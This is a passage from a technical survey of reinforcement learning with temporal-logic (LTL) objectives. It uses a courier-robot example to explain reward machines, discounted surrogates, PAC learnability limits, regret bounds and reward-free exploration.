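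G F g is harder to turn into rewards. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the store, a robot that goes there once every million steps satisfies the formula but earns an average reward of only 0.000001. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only labels can express G F g correctly for all MDPs. Whatever rewards the machine gives, visits can be so rare that the average reward is almost the same as with no visits. They left open whether a machine designed for an MDP's particular states and actions could succeed.

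*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answers this question. It first shows that memory is essential, using the car that must visit the petrol station exactly once. In state s₀ the car can stay (action a) or drive to the station (action b), and from the station it drives back. Nothing is random. Suppose that some reward function R, without memory, made only correct policies optimal:

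- A correct policy stays for a while, visits the station once, returns and then stays forever. Its average reward is R(s₀, a, s₀), because the trip takes only a few steps.
- A car that never leaves also has an average reward of R(s₀, a, s₀), but it violates the specification.

Therefore, if either policy is optimal, both are, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works even though the transition probabilities are fully known. A reward machine that counts visits as "none", "one" or "more" solves the problem by outputting a reward of 1 at each step while the count is "one".

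#### The general construction

Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The designer can then find the accepting end components of the product. Giving a reward of 1 at every step inside one of them is not enough, because a robot can stay inside the component and still fail the specification. In the safe version of the courier, for example, the robot can fail G F g by waiting at home forever.

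The construction therefore uses *simple* accepting components, which have exactly one action per state:

1. Choose a list of simple accepting components that covers every state belonging to one.
2. Assign to each covered state the action from the first component on the list that contains it.
3. Output 1 at each step in a covered state, and 0 elsewhere.
4. If the agent ever takes a different action in a covered state, move the machine to a sink and output 0 forever.

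A run that follows the assigned actions eventually settles in one component and visits all of that component's states again and again, so it satisfies the specification with probability 1. It follows that a policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability. Conversely, if any policy is changed to follow the assigned actions once it enters a covered state, its average reward is then at least as high as its original satisfaction probability. The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and every policy that achieves the first also achieves the second.

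The conversion adds one state, the sink. In the courier example, the machine has five states, and the only simple accepting component is waiting at home after the delivery. The long route has an average reward of exactly 0.9 and the short route 0.8, even if the robot leaves home with probability only 0.01 per step.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine must store every product transition seen so far. Its states are triples (q, f, E), where q is the automaton state, f records whether the agent has strayed from its assigned actions, and E is the set of transitions seen. The machine computes the accepting components from E. The result can be wrong at first, because after one safe return trip, going back and forth by the short route looks like an accepting component. The robot's first fall adds a transition to E, and the machine then corrects its list of components.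 A new transition also gives an agent that has strayed another chance.

This machine is exponentially large. The courier has 20 combinations of location, automaton state and action, each with three conceivable destinations, so there are 60 conceivable transitions and the machine may need 4 × 2 × 2⁶⁰ states, or about 9 billion billion. A program needn't build them all, because only 15 of the transitions can occur, but a learner still has to treat "at home" as a different state for each set E it has seen.

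The translation is exact for every P and every LTL formula. It is robust, since a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. The impossibility result for robust reductions doesn't apply, because average rewards are very sensitive to small changes in P. A reward machine built for a given set of states and actions can express any LTL objective. Shao and Kwiatkowska described reward machines as strictly less expressive than LTL, which is true of machines that read only labels.

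Average rewards are harder to learn from than discounted ones, so the paper uses a series of discounted problems instead. In round k, the agent solves a problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, with accuracy increasing and the chance of failure shrinking each round. With probability 1, all policies from some round on are optimal. For the courier that leaves home one time in a hundred, γ passes the threshold in round 793, but the agent cannot know this. Palasamudram and colleagues criticise the method for not showing when the policy becomes optimal, and propose learning reachability directly, without rewards.

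### Is the problem still reward-free?

A surrogate reward puts R and γ back into the model that the algorithm works on, but the goal is still to satisfy the specification, so a surrogate can be wrong. With γ = 0.8, the courier maximises its return by taking the short route, yet it succeeds less often than it could. If the reward defined the task, the short route would be the correct choice.

This affects how to test a learned policy. Shao and Kwiatkowska object that earlier experiments judged policies by their rewards or value estimates, so they use the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that a policy satisfies its specification. That requires the true transition probabilities, so it suits benchmarks better than real robots. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fixes the agents' final strategies and estimates each satisfaction probability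 from new runs, which is possible because its traces are finite.

During training, though, the agent responds only to the surrogate, and an exact surrogate may be a poor teacher. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, note that rewards from logical formulas tend to be rare, because the agent earns nothing until it completes the task. They keep the reward and get more out of each attempt:

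- The program knows the reward machine, so it can work out what each observed step would have meant in every other machine state. One trip to the store teaches the courier about collecting the parcel and about going out again after the delivery.
- After a failed attempt, the program can replay it as if the place the robot actually reached had been the goal. This is *hindsight experience replay*, the "HER" of the title.

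In their continuous-control experiments, combining the two worked better than the first alone.

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) reward the agent according to how well it currently satisfies the specification. Propositions have values between 0 and 1, and F takes the highest value along a finite trace while G takes the lowest. In their experiments, these rewards did at least as well as true-or-false rewards on a measure of task completion, and better in some environments.

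But a graded reward replaces the specification as well as the learning signal. If g measures how close the courier is to the store, a policy that always gets exactly halfway has an expected degree of 0.5 for F g. A policy that reaches the store with probability 0.4, and otherwise stays at the far end, has an expected degree of only 0.4. The first policy therefore gets the higher graded reward, even though it never reaches the store.

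## What can be guaranteed when the probabilities are unknown

Every discounted surrogate needs a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A learner can avoid surrogates by estimating the probabilities from experience and planning on the estimated model. It is hard to determine how much experience is enough, and for most specifications no finite amount is enough without further information about the world.

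In the usual setting, the learner knows the states, actions, labels and specification, but not P. It can act in the world or in a simulator, and return to the initial state at any time. After N sampled transitions it outputs a policy. A *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct") means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The δ allows for unlucky samples. N may depend on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions, but not on P, because the learner then couldn't work out when to stop.

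### Two worlds that look the same

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee covering all MDPs if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version at about the same time.

The main idea needs only two small worlds. Both have a start, a goal and a trap, and the agent can't leave the goal or the trap:

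| Action at the start | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| left | goal with probability p, otherwise stays | trap with probability p, otherwise stays |
| right | trap with probability p, otherwise stays | goal with probability p, otherwise stays |

The specification is F goal. In World 1, an agent that always goes left succeeds with probability 1, however small p is. In World 2, it must always go right. The agent doesn't know which world it is in and learns nothing until it first leaves the start.

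The probability that this happens at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the agent will see it in 10,000 tries about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases it can only guess, so its overall chance of choosing the right action is about 50.5%.

Every policy eventually leaves the start by going either left or right. One direction succeeds in World 1 and the other in World 2, so the policy's success probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, and at least one of them is at most 1/2. Therefore, for any ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both worlds.

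If the samples contain no exit from the start, they look the same in both worlds. In at least one world, the learner then outputs a bad policy with probability 1/2 or more. Its total chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, which must not exceed δ, so

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be smaller still, no fixed N is enough for every p. The bound holds even if the learner may sample any action in any state without first having to reach it.

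#### From one formula to all the others

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a trace that satisfies or violates it by repeating some pattern forever, although a different continuation after any number of repetitions would reverse the outcome. For G ¬x, the pattern is staying out of the stairwell, and a later fall would violate the formula. For F g, the pattern is staying away from the store, and a later visit would satisfy the formula. They find such a pattern in the formula's Rabin automaton and use it to label the states of the two worlds, replacing single states with chains where necessary. A policy then satisfies the new formula exactly as often as it satisfies F goal in the original pair.

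The courier's task isn't finitary either, so it has no PAC guarantee, even though the courier's world has only three states. A version with a deadline, "deliver within ten steps, without a fall in those ten steps", is finitary, and known algorithms for rewards over a fixed number of steps can learn it with a PAC guarantee.

The trip back from the store takes one of the ten steps, which leaves nine for getting there. With the usual probabilities, the deadline lowers the best success probability only from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8996. But suppose the long route leaves the robot at home 99.9% of the time, and the odds of reaching the store rather than the stairwell are still nine to one. The best probability within ten steps is then 0.8008. The robot achieves it by trying the long route up to eight times, taking the short one at the ninth step if it is still at home, and keeping the tenth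 step for the return. To choose a deadline that does little harm, the designer must therefore know how likely the long route is to leave the robot at home.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. On the two-world example, they measured how often each algorithm learned a policy within 0.1 of the best, using five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For every p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell from these results how many are needed.

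### Why discounted rewards escape the problem

Discounted rewards have PAC guarantees in the same environments. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) explains this by their *uniform continuity*. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other.

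With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after step H are worth at most 0.99ᴴ / 0.01 in total. This bound is below 0.01 once H reaches 917, so the learner can ignore the rest of the run. The 0-or-1 payoff of F g has no such cutoff, because however large H is, two runs can agree for the first H steps and then only one of them reaches the store.

The proof cuts each run off after H steps and treats every history up to that length as a separate state. This gives a problem with a fixed number of steps, which a known algorithm solves with a PAC guarantee. The number of histories grows exponentially with H, but the definition of PAC used here requires only that N be finite. If a program can compute the objective to any desired accuracy, it can also compute H, and the guarantee then covers computing time as well as samples.

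Yang and colleagues apply the result to reward machines with discounting, to Bozkurt and colleagues' surrogate with both discount factors fixed, and to geometric LTL, a variant of LTL in which each temporal operator has a random time limit. Uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a PAC guarantee, though Yang and colleagues conjecture that most of the learnable objectives in the literature are uniformly continuous.

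However, the guarantee applies to the surrogate and is of little use in the two worlds. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million. Always choosing the right action has an expected discounted return of about 0.0001, and always choosing the wrong one returns 0. Both are within 0.01 of the best, so the learner can meet the guarantee without finding out which world it is in. But always choosing the right action satisfies F goal with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one satisfies it with probability 0.

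### What extra knowledge buys

The two worlds are hard only because p can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the learner knows a number p_min such that every possible transition has at least that probability. If an action has some exit that the learner hasn't seen, the chance of missing it n times in a row is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For this to be at most δ, the learner needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

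With p_min = 0.05, 90 tries bring the chance of missing an exit below 1%. The courier's smallest probability, the risk of falling on the long route, is also 0.05. If the robot has taken the long route 90 times without a fall, it can conclude with 99% confidence that the route is safe. It can't conclude this without a known p_min, because 90 tries on a route with a 1% risk would also pass without a fall about 40% of the time. The distinction between a small risk and no risk is crucial for G ¬x, since a robot that repeatedly takes a route with any risk will eventually fall.

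Learning the whole graph takes more tries, because the learner must be right about every transition at once. The courier has five state-action pairs, each with at most 1 / 0.05 = 20 outcomes, so there are at most 100 transitions. With 180 tries of each pair, the chance of error is about 0.01% per transition and below 1% in total. The learner can then find the end components and the almost-sure winning set, which depend only on the graph. It still has to estimate the probabilities, but p_min also limits how rarely the agent can make progress towards its target, so a finite number of samples is enough.

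Other assumptions limit time directly. One bounds a mixing time, roughly how long a run takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Another sets a bound L on the *expected conditional distance*, the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the second bound for games between two players. Stopping after 2(L + 1)/ε steps lowers the probability of reaching the target by at most ε/2, so the problem reduces to one with a fixed number of steps. On the long route the courier takes two steps on average to reach the store, so with L = 2 and ε = 0.1 the limit is 60 steps. If that route left the courier at home 99.9% of the time, L would be 1,000 and the limit would be 20,020 steps.

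A learner with none of this knowledge can still report its progress. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 algorithm by Pranav Ashok and colleagues that runs for a chosen time and returns a policy and an ε. The ε may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Counting the cost of learning

A PAC guarantee concerns the policy that the learner ends up with. For a robot that learns on the job, the failures along the way matter too. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure them by *regret*. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

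R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

A courier that always takes the short route has a regret of 0.1 per episode, which adds up to 1,000 after 10,000 episodes. An algorithm is "regret-free" if its average regret per episode, R(K)/K, tends to 0, even if the total R(K) keeps growing.

The algorithm is for reach-avoid tasks. In each episode it does the following:

1. It builds an interval model from all the transitions seen so far, wide enough to contain the true MDP with high probability.
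2. It picks the most favourable MDP in this model and computes the best policy for it.
3. It follows this policy until the agent reaches the goal or a deadline passes. If the agent enters a state to avoid, it goes back to the initial state and carries on.

The second step is the opposite of robust planning, which assumes the least favourable MDP. In the earlier interval example, where the robot had rarely tried the long route, a robust planner takes the short one. But in the best case the intervals allow, the long route leads to the store with probability 0.5 and to the stairwell with probability 0.02, so repeating it succeeds with probability 0.5 / 0.52, or about 0.96. The short route succeeds with probability at most 0.82, so the optimistic robot tries the long route. Either the long route turns out to be good, or the new data narrow the intervals until it no longer looks good.

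The deadline stops the agent from endlessly following a policy that never reaches the goal. In episode k, it is the smallest number of steps after which the probability that the agent has not reached the goal, under the optimistic model, is at most 1/√k. If the estimates were accurate and the courier took the long route, its deadline for reaching the store would be 6 steps in episode 100 and 10 steps in episode 10,000.

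The proof also relies on this choice. Call an episode "slow" if the deadline passes and "fast" otherwise. A slow episode adds at most 1 to the regret, and if the model were exact, the expected number of slow episodes would be at most 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K, which is below 2√K. In fast episodes, the regret is limited by the gap between the optimistic model and the real world, which shrinks as the counts grow. Errors in the model add further terms, but the total is still of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per episode.

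For general LTL, the algorithm first uses a known p_min to learn the graph. It then builds the product with a Rabin automaton and treats accepting end components as the goal and all other end components as states to avoid. As written, it checks only maximal end components, so it can miss solutions such as waiting at home to satisfy F G h when the short route is safe. Removing the Fin states of each Rabin pair before looking for components, as planners do, would fix this.

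Majumdar and colleagues tested the reach-avoid algorithm on square grids where a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and hitting a wall ends the attempt. They gave the algorithm the graph, so the experiments don't include the work of learning it. On a six-by-six grid with 17 states, the average regret over ten runs fell quickly, and the algorithm found an optimal policy within the first few episodes. On a four-by-four grid, it converged much faster than ω-PAC, an algorithm by Mateo Perez and colleagues that has a PAC guarantee for LTL. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the difference to their algorithm's use of early, rough estimates, whereas ω-PAC waits for enough samples before it updates its policy. The four-by-four grid has only five states because all the wall cells count as one, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger problems.

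A user could in principle stop learning once the bound on the average regret is small enough, but the bound is far too loose for this to be practical. For the five-state grid, even if no episode lasted more than ten steps, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 with δ = 0.1 would take over a billion episodes.

### Guessing the missing number

Palasamudram and colleagues observe that a learner who doesn't know p_min can guess it and keep lowering the guess. Their algorithm learns reachability without converting it to rewards. In stage k, its guess for p_min, the tolerance ε and the allowed chance of failure δ are all 1/2ᵏ.

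In each stage, the algorithm runs simulations that mostly follow the best actions found so far but sometimes choose actions at random. It then lowers every estimated transition probability by a margin that covers sampling error, which leaves some probability unassigned. The algorithm counts the unassigned part as failure to get a lower bound on an action's value, and as success to get an upper bound. It collapses the end components and iterates both bounds, as in interval iteration.

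Suppose that the courier has tried each route equally often and that the observed frequencies match the true probabilities. With 99% confidence for each transition, the bounds on reaching the store are:

| Tries of each route | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.84 to 0.93 |

After 10,000 tries the bounds prove that the long route is better. After 1,000 they don't, but the algorithm picks the action with the highest upper bound, so it already chooses the long route.

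The proof that the policies eventually become optimal has three steps:

1. At some stage the guess falls below the true p_min. From then on, enough simulations give a PAC guarantee, so the stage's policy is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
2. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, a policy that is within 1/2ᵏ of the best must be exactly optimal.
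3. The chances of failure, 1/2ᵏ, have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after the last of them every policy is optimal.

For the courier, the guess first falls below 0.05 at stage 5, where it is 1/32. By stage 4, the tolerance is already smaller than the 0.1 gap between the two routes. The guarantee of exact optimality therefore starts at stage 5. The probability that at least one stage from the tenth on produces a wrong policy is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + … = 1/512.

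The learner can't do this calculation, because it knows neither p_min nor the gap. Palasamudram and colleagues give a lower bound on the gap in terms of the numbers of states and actions and the denominators of the probabilities, but the bound is extremely conservative. For the courier it is about 10⁻⁵⁰, and the tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 166. The proof also requires impractically large samples, with more than 10²¹ tries of each relevant action at stage 5. The program that Palasamudram and colleagues tested makes practical adjustments to the procedure.

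The learner ran ten times on each of nine standard verification benchmarks, with one processor core, 1 GB of memory and a limit of 36 hours. The policies settled at a median of stage 2 and an average of stage 2.3. Good policies can appear long before the learner can prove that they are good. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the policy's probability of reaching the target had its final value from stage 2 on, while the value bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

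The results at stage 2 don't come from the theorem. With a guess of 1/4, 17 tries seem enough for 99% confidence that an action has no further exits, but there is a 42% chance that no fall occurs in 17 tries of the courier's long route. Some of the benchmarks may also be easy. On Zeroconf, the best possible probability is 0, so every policy is optimal from the start.

The algorithm takes its target states as given. For a co-safe formula, these states come directly from the automaton. For other LTL formulas, the target is the almost-sure winning set. This set depends on which transitions are possible, so a learner would have to recompute it whenever it observes a new transition. Random exploration eventually reveals every transition the agent can encounter, so this set would also be correct from some stage on.

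### Learning without a model

Storing a full model takes up to |S|²|A| numbers, while a table with one value per state and action takes |S||A|. With 10,000 states and four actions, the model takes up to 400 million numbers and the table takes 40,000. Algorithms like Q-learning need only the table, but without discounting they run into spurious solutions of the reachability equations, such as those the courier's "wait" loop creates.

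Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, use discounting to remove these solutions and then do without it. Their algorithm improves one policy repeatedly:

1. For the current policy, estimate the discounted value of reaching the target from each state. This is positive if the policy can reach the target from there and 0 if it can't.
2. Fix the value of every state with an estimate of almost 0 at exactly 0. These states form the "clamp set".
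3. Estimate the other states' values without discounting. After each sampled step from s to s′, move the estimate for s part of the way towards the estimate for s′.
4. In each state, switch to another action only if it is strictly better than the current one.

Suppose the courier starts with the policy of waiting at home. The discounted value of home is 0, so home goes into the clamp set. The short route is then worth 0.8 and the long one only 0.5 × 0 + 0.45 = 0.45, so the courier switches to the short route. It next switches to the long route, as in ordinary policy iteration. Waiting for a step is then worth 0.9, the same as the long route. The courier switches only to a strictly better action, so it never goes back to waiting.

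Xuan and Wang prove that the algorithm stops at an optimal policy after finitely many changes. The theorem assumes that the estimates in each round have converged, that the values used to compare actions are exact, and that the threshold for "almost 0" is smaller than every positive discounted value. A safe threshold therefore depends on the unknown probabilities, just like a safe discount factor. With the values in their experiment, γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.001, the algorithm would treat a courier with less than about a 0.00005 probability per step of reaching the store as one that never gets there. The threshold only has to separate zero from non-zero values, though, and needn't preserve the ranking of policies.

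They tested the algorithm on a grid with many traps, where the robot must visit A and then B. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1. The product has 60 states. They designed the grid so that discounting is misleading:

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Discounted value, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Misleading alternative | 0.675 | 0.404 |

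The algorithm found an optimal policy after seven improvements. Its value estimates were never off by more than 0.018, and its final clamp set contained exactly the right 18 states. The experiment covered a single small example and used a constant step size, while the theorem requires step sizes that shrink over time. The method also needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) presents Quasar, an algorithm that needs only one table and no parameter for converting the specification into rewards. Its long-run guarantee matches that of Palasamudram and colleagues, but holds only for MDPs without end components. The courier's "wait" loop is an end component, so the guarantee doesn't cover the courier unless someone removes that action first.

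### Four kinds of promise

These results promise different things:

| Promise | Meaning | Extra knowledge needed for general LTL | Does the learner know when to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | after N samples, the policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ | p_min or a limit on time | yes, after N samples |
| Regret of order √K | the average shortfall over K episodes tends to 0 | p_min | yes, when the bound is small enough |
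| Convergence in value | the policies' satisfaction probabilities tend to the best one | none | no |
| Eventual exact optimality | after some stage, every policy is optimal | none | no |

A regret guarantee allows a learner to use bad policies forever, as long as they become rare. Suppose the courier takes the short route in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the long route in all the others. Its regret after K episodes is at most 0.1 × √K, so its average regret per episode tends to 0, even though it never gives up the short route. The values of its policies don't converge, because the satisfaction probability drops back to 0.8 whenever it takes that route.

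If the courier instead chose the short route with probability 1/k in episode k, and otherwise the long one, its satisfaction probability would tend to 0.9 without ever reaching it, so its policies would converge in value without being exactly optimal. This cannot happen with algorithms that output only deterministic memoryless policies on a fixed product. Such policies have only finitely many values, and a sequence of these values can converge to the best one only by eventually staying there. Palasamudram and colleagues claim only convergence in value for the method that learns through average rewards, but its policies are also all optimal from some round on.

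The last two guarantees are consistent with the impossibility theorem because neither sets a time limit. In the two worlds where p is one in a million, the learner eventually sees an exit from the start state and chooses correctly from then on, but seeing that exit takes a million tries on average. Until then its policy is a guess, and it can't tell from the data how long the wait will be.

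## One model or one agent for many specifications

A reward-free model describes only how the world responds to actions, so transition probabilities learned for one specification remain valid for the next. A new specification requires a new automaton, a new product MDP and a new policy, but no new data. Transition probabilities can also be reused when a reward function changes, provided they are stored separately from it. A Q-learning agent doesn't store them separately, and its learned values depend on both the transitions and the reward it was trained on, so they don't carry over to a new task in the same way.

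Suppose that the courier has learned its probabilities exactly. It can then plan for all of these tasks:

| Task | Formula | Best policy | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| one safe delivery | G ¬x ∧ F(g ∧ F h) | long until it reaches the store, back, then wait | 0.9 |
| two safe deliveries | G ¬x ∧ F(g ∧ X F(g ∧ F h)) | the same trip twice, then wait | 0.81 |
| at the store after one step | X g | short | 0.8 |
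| store first, stairwell later | F(g ∧ F x) | long until it reaches the store, back, then either route until it falls | 0.9 |

The second task needs an automaton with five states. After the first trip the robot's chance of success is 0.9, as before, so its chance at the start is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the last task the stairwell is the goal, so a reward function that penalised falls would be wrong, but the labels need no change.

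Reuse works only if the labels record every fact the new specification refers to and the data cover whatever the new task depends on. For example, a courier that learned to make one safe delivery may have tried the short route only five times. If it fell on at least three of those trips, which has about a 6% chance of happening, it would estimate the short route's chance of reaching the store at 0.4 or less and wrongly take the long route for X g.

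### Exploring before the task is known

Reward-free exploration, in which reward functions arrive only after the agent has collected its data, is meant to prevent such gaps. In the version of Jin and colleagues, episodes last H steps, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent must find a policy within ε of the best for every reward function, even one that an adversary has chosen. Their method works as follows:

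1. For each state s and step h, invent a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on this reward, which finds policies that reach s at step h about as often as possible. Then make the choice of action there random, so that the agent tries every action.
2. Pool all these policies. Repeatedly pick one at random, run it for an episode and record what happens.
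3. Estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan on the estimated model.

The courier robot's best policy for reaching "in the stairwell after one step" is to take the short route, which leads there with probability 0.2. The robot falls down the stairs on purpose, because a later task might depend on what happens there. A safety specification that arrives after exploration can't prevent these falls.

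Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't collect enough data about them. For S states and episodes of H steps, Jin and colleagues ignore a state at step h if no policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ = ε/(2SH²). There are SH combinations of state and step, and an episode's rewards add up to at most H, so the ignored combinations together change a policy's value by at most SH × δ × H = ε/2.

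For the remaining combinations, if some policy takes an action in a state at step h with probability p, a recorded episode contains this event with probability at least p/(2SAH), where A is the number of actions. With enough episodes, the estimated model predicts the value of every policy under every reward function to within ε, although individual probabilities in rarely visited states may still be far off. In the real world, the best policy in the estimated model is at most 2ε worse than the true best policy, since the model may overestimate the value of the former by up to ε and underestimate that of the latter by up to ε.

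#### How many episodes this takes

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε episodes. They also prove that every method needs at least about H²S²A/ε², which is S times as many as for a single known reward. The extra factor of S arises because a learner that must be ready for every reward has to accurately estimate the whole distribution over next states, which can have S outcomes, while a learner with one reward only has to estimate the average value of the next state.

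*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raises the lower bound to about H³S²A/ε² for environments whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The 2021 algorithm of Ménard and colleagues already achieves this rate, so the main worst-case question is settled.

The extra factor S disappears if only a limited number of reward functions can come up later. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the best possible leading term for this case, and Ridel and Cohen reduce the remaining term. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows all M reward functions before it starts. Their algorithm uses one shared model to compute an optimistic value estimate for each reward function, and compares it with a cautious estimate from fresh data.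 It explores more often for the rewards where the two estimates are far apart. The amount of exploration needed grows only with log M, which is about 7 for 1,000 tasks.

The "lower-order" terms can matter more than the name suggests. The last column of this table gives the accuracy ε at which the leading term overtakes the other one, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a world with S = 3, A = 3 and H = 10:

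| Result | Later rewards | Leading term | Lower-order term | Leading term is larger if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | H⁵S²A/ε² | H⁷S⁴A/ε | ε < 1/900 |
| *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration* | a limited set | H³SA/ε² | H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε | ε < 1/729,000 |
| Ridel and Cohen | a limited set | H³SA/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε | ε < 1/30 |
| Chen and Zhang | M known functions | H³SA log M/ε² | none | always |

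These are all worst-case bounds, and easier worlds may need fewer episodes. In *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023) measure how hard it is to collect a required number of samples in a particular world. If a mixture of policies takes action a in state s at step h with probability ρ, collecting the n samples required of that triple (s, a, h) takes about n/ρ episodes. The largest n/ρ across all triples determines the total, so the best mixture minimizes it.

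Suppose the courier needs 100 samples of every available action in every state it can occupy during its first two steps. The best mixture takes about 825 episodes, starting with the short route in 58% of them, waiting in 30% and the long route in 12%. The short route gets the largest share because it is the quickest way to collect data from the stairwell.

*Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021) describes an exploration method for linear mixture MDPs that outputs only an estimated model. Any planner can then use this model to compute a good policy for any reward, without the exploration data.

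### Do the guarantees cover specifications?

These theorems cover rewards that depend on the current state, action and step. The reward for a specification also depends on the automaton state, and so does the policy. The agent could explore the product MDP instead, but that requires choosing the specification before exploration, and the aim is to explore first and choose specifications later.

For specifications that the first H steps always settle, exploring the original MDP is enough. Jin and colleagues don't prove this. The following argument is an informal extension of their result:

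1. The automaton is known, so the agent has to estimate only P. The estimated probabilities at the product state (s, q) are therefore exactly as accurate as those at s.
2. Take any policy that uses the automaton state. Some policy that uses only the current state and step takes each action in each state, at each step, with the same overall probability. The coverage guarantee therefore applies to both.
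3. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the model misjudges the probability of every set of next states by at most η, using the model instead of the real world for one step changes the success probability by at most η. Over H steps, the change is at most Hη.

If every estimate for the courier is accurate to within η = 0.001, the model predicts every policy's success probability to within 0.01 for any specification that is decided within ten steps. The policy with the highest predicted success probability then has a true success probability within 0.02 of the best possible.

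In general, the estimates aren't all equally accurate, so the third step has to weight each error by how often the policy encounters it. A rough calculation then gives about S³A²H³/ε² recorded episodes, in addition to those needed to find the exploration policies. This number doesn't depend on the size of the automaton, so the same data work for a formula with four automaton states or four thousand, although planning takes longer with four thousand. The powers of S and A are higher than in the bounds for rewards, and this calculation doesn't show whether the higher powers are necessary.

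Chen and Zhang's result is harder to extend to specifications because its M reward functions share one set of states. If each of M specifications has its own four-state automaton, a joint automaton may need 4ᴹ states.

Without a time limit, the third step fails because small errors can add up indefinitely. Suppose the long route carries a 0.001 risk of a fall, but the robot has never fallen there and the risk is 0 in its model. The model's predictions for ten steps are still within 0.01 of the true probabilities. But for the task G F g ∧ G ¬x, the model predicts that the robot will succeed with probability 1 if it goes back and forth by the long route, when in fact it will eventually fall with probability 1. More data would reveal this risk but might miss a smaller one, and the PAC impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every MDP.

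An agent that knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities could learn the graph once. For each later specification, it could then find the end components by combining this graph with the specification's automaton.

### Agents that take the formula as input

Counting transitions is impractical for a robot that uses camera images or moves through continuous space. Another way to handle many specifications is to train one neural network on many formulas, with the current formula as part of its input. The aim is for the network to also satisfy formulas it wasn't trained on.

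LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) uses formula progression to rewrite the formula so that it describes only what remains to be done. A graph neural network processes the rewritten formula as a tree of operators and propositions and turns it into a list of numbers. The policy network uses these numbers and the robot's observations to choose an action. The agent needs no automaton, but the graph neural network has to learn from examples what each arrangement of operators means.

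DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate (2025), gives the network something simpler to interpret:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton.
2. It looks for paths through the automaton that lead to acceptance, and turns each path into a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal states what to reach and what to avoid on the way.
3. A network encodes the chosen sequence as a list of numbers.
4. The policy uses this list and the observations to choose actions, and the sequence gets shorter as the agent completes subgoals.

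For the courier, the sequence would be "reach g, avoid x", then "reach h, avoid x", and after that only "avoid x". Many different formulas lead to similar sequences, so a new formula may produce a sequence similar to those the network was trained on.

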